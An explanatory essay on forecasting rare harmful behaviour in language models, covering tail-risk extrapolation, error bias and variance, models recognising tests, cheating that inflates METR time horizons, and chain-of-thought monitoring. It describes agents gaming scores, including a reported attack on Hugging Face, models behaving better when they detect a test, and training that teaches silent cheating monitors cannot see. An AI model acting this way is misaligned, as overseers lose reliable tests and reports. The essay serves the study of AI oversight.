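*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) estimates how likely a request is to produce a harmful answer, even if it never does so in the test. Researchers can do this because a language model assigns a probability to every token it might write. The probability of a harmful answer is negligible for most requests and much higher for a few. As a sample of requests grows, the highest probability in it rises, and Jones and colleagues found that it rises regularly enough to extrapolate to larger samples.

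Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If the pattern holds, the riskiest of a million requests will have a 1 in 10 chance. The developer has seen no harmful answers, but can already expect that someone among the first few million users will get one. The real pattern is less tidy, and Jones and colleagues fit a curve to the riskiest part of the sample. For behaviour such as helping with dangerous chemistry, their forecasts held for up to about a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

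The method assumes that the requests people make after the test will resemble those in it. People who want dangerous instructions will try wordings that no ordinary user would think of, and they will share the ones that work, so the riskiest request might become the most popular within a week. A forecast based on ordinary traffic is therefore useful for predicting accidents, but it probably underestimates the risk from deliberate attacks.

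### Consistent and random errors

Whether a failure will happen again depends on the kind of error. Suppose one bathroom scale always reads 2 kg too heavy, while another reads 2 kg too heavy half the time and 2 kg too light the rest. Both have an average squared error of 4, but the first scale's error is predictable, so its owner can subtract 2 kg from each reading. Nobody can predict whether the second scale's next reading will be too heavy or too light, though averaging many readings gives the right weight.

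Most errors are a mixture. For repeated attempts at the same task,

average squared error = (average error)² + variance

The first term on the right, called bias, is the consistent part, and the variance is the random part. A scale that reads 1 kg too high half the time and 3 kg too high the rest has an average error of 2 and a variance of 1. Its average squared error is 4 + 1 = 5, and one fifth of that is random.

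*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) applies this split to language models by giving them the same task many times. It examines whether capable models will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors became. The effect of model size varied across experiments, but in several of them larger models had a larger random share.

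If this continues, the failures of future systems on long tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the results of a plan. Random errors can have a stable rate, so a forecaster may be able to predict how many will occur but not where, just as an insurer can predict how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which. Asking a model several times and taking the majority answer also helps against random errors, but not against consistent ones, which every copy of the model will repeat.

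But a rising random share can be misleading. If training cuts the scale's average error from 2 kg to 1 kg and leaves the variance at 1, the random share rises from a fifth to a half, although the readings are no more erratic than before. The share also doesn't measure how serious the errors are. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents running the same model joined the same attack, and a few consistent errors of that kind would do more harm than many random ones.

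### When a model treats a test as a test

All forecasts from tests assume that a model behaves in the test as it will in use. Models can sometimes distinguish the two, because test questions have a recognisable style, describe people in little detail, and present situations that often seem designed to offer one particular temptation.

If a model can recognise tests, forecasts based on them can be far too low. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real cases, recognises nine tests out of ten, and never misbehaves when it recognises a test. The tests will then show misbehaviour in 0.1% of cases, a tenth of the true rate. Restaurants also clean up when they know an inspector is coming, but an inspector can visit a real restaurant unannounced. A laboratory has to build an imitation of the outside world, including the emails and files, and a single careless detail may reveal that it is a test.

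This can happen without the model intending it. Training could leave a model with good habits that depend on features that tests share, much as Betley and colleagues' models misbehaved only when a trigger word was present. Chen and colleagues warn that when developers repeatedly train a model to correct failures found in tests, they can fit it to those tests and may teach it to hide the problem instead of removing it.

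Recognising a test can also make an AI behave worse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so mainly to find out how their test was scored. The attack was real, but it is hard to predict from it how an agent would behave when booking flights, where there is no score to investigate.

Cheating distorts measurements of ability as well. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026 its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if runs in which the model had cheated were counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they were counted as successes. The gap is so large because METR has few very long tasks, so a handful of disputed runs on them can change the estimate greatly.

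A manager would draw very different conclusions from the two figures. If we again assume for simplicity that the risk of failure is the same for every hour of work, a model with an 11-hour horizon fails about one in 16 one-hour tasks, and one with a 270-hour horizon fails about one in 390. The 11-hour figure is the safer guide for someone who needs the work done as requested, because a cheat that earns a passing score is of no use to a customer. It may still understate what the model can do, since the model might have completed some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if it had not found a way to cheat.

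### Reading a model's reasoning

Test results can mislead, so a developer can also look at how the model arrived at them. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it acts, and a second program, usually another language model, can read this text and raise an alarm. An agent that is about to tamper with a scoring program may first write that it plans to do so, which makes monitoring a kind of short-range forecast. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that watching this reasoning can be far more effective than watching only what a model does. OpenAI says its monitors would have given more than a day's warning of the break-in at Hugging Face if they had been running.

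Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, gives two reasons to read a model's chain of thought. First, a transformer can do only a limited number of steps before it writes a token, so a plan that needs many steps will tend to leave a trace in the text. Second, models have difficulty keeping information out of their reasoning, even when told to.

Training can destroy this advantage. Suppose a developer rewards a model for its results but penalises it for writing about cheating. Attempts that cheat silently will score higher than attempts that mention the cheating, so training will make silent cheating more common, and the monitor won't detect it. If the developer rewards only the results, both kinds of attempt score the same, and the model has no direct incentive to hide anything. For this reason OpenAI has tried not to train its models on the content of their reasoning.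 Pachocki says that OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to avoid later pressure to make it presentable.

Researchers never expected the advantage to be permanent. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, including Pachocki, warned that it might not survive changes in training or even further growth of the models. Korbak's list of threats includes reasoning that drifts away from readable English and new designs that reason in numbers instead of words. Writing about how far models can control their own reasoning, OpenAI still described that reasoning as generally easy to monitor, but expected that this might change.

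By September 2026, Pachocki had reported that OpenAI's tests indicated the company could rely less and less on this kind of monitoring, and he gave three causes.

Early models finished reasoning before they answered, while current agents alternate between reasoning, writing to colleagues and using tools. Developers have to train what agents say to people and to other agents, and it is becoming difficult to do this without also training the reasoning in between.

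Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at controlling it. This weakens Korbak's second reason, that models struggle to leave things out.

Better pretraining has made models much more capable when they don't write out any reasoning. A task that once took a page of written steps may now take none, which leaves a monitor with nothing to read. The architecture still limits how many computational steps a model can take within one token, but a more capable model may do more in each step.

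Pachocki gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how fast the decline is. But he has little reason to exaggerate it, because OpenAI relies mainly on this kind of monitoring to check how its models generalise. He also describes a problem that would remain even if the reasoning were completely honest. A model that has learned to think in well-meaning terms, and is then trained hard on very difficult goals, can learn to twist that thinking to justify whatever achieves them. People do this too, and their sincere explanations of why a rule didn't apply on one occasion do little to help others predict what they will do on the next.

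OpenAI is working on monitors that analyse a network's internal activity along with its words. Such a monitor could in principle detect a plan that the model never writes down. To train it to recognise plans in that activity, its makers need examples in which they already know what the model was going to do.
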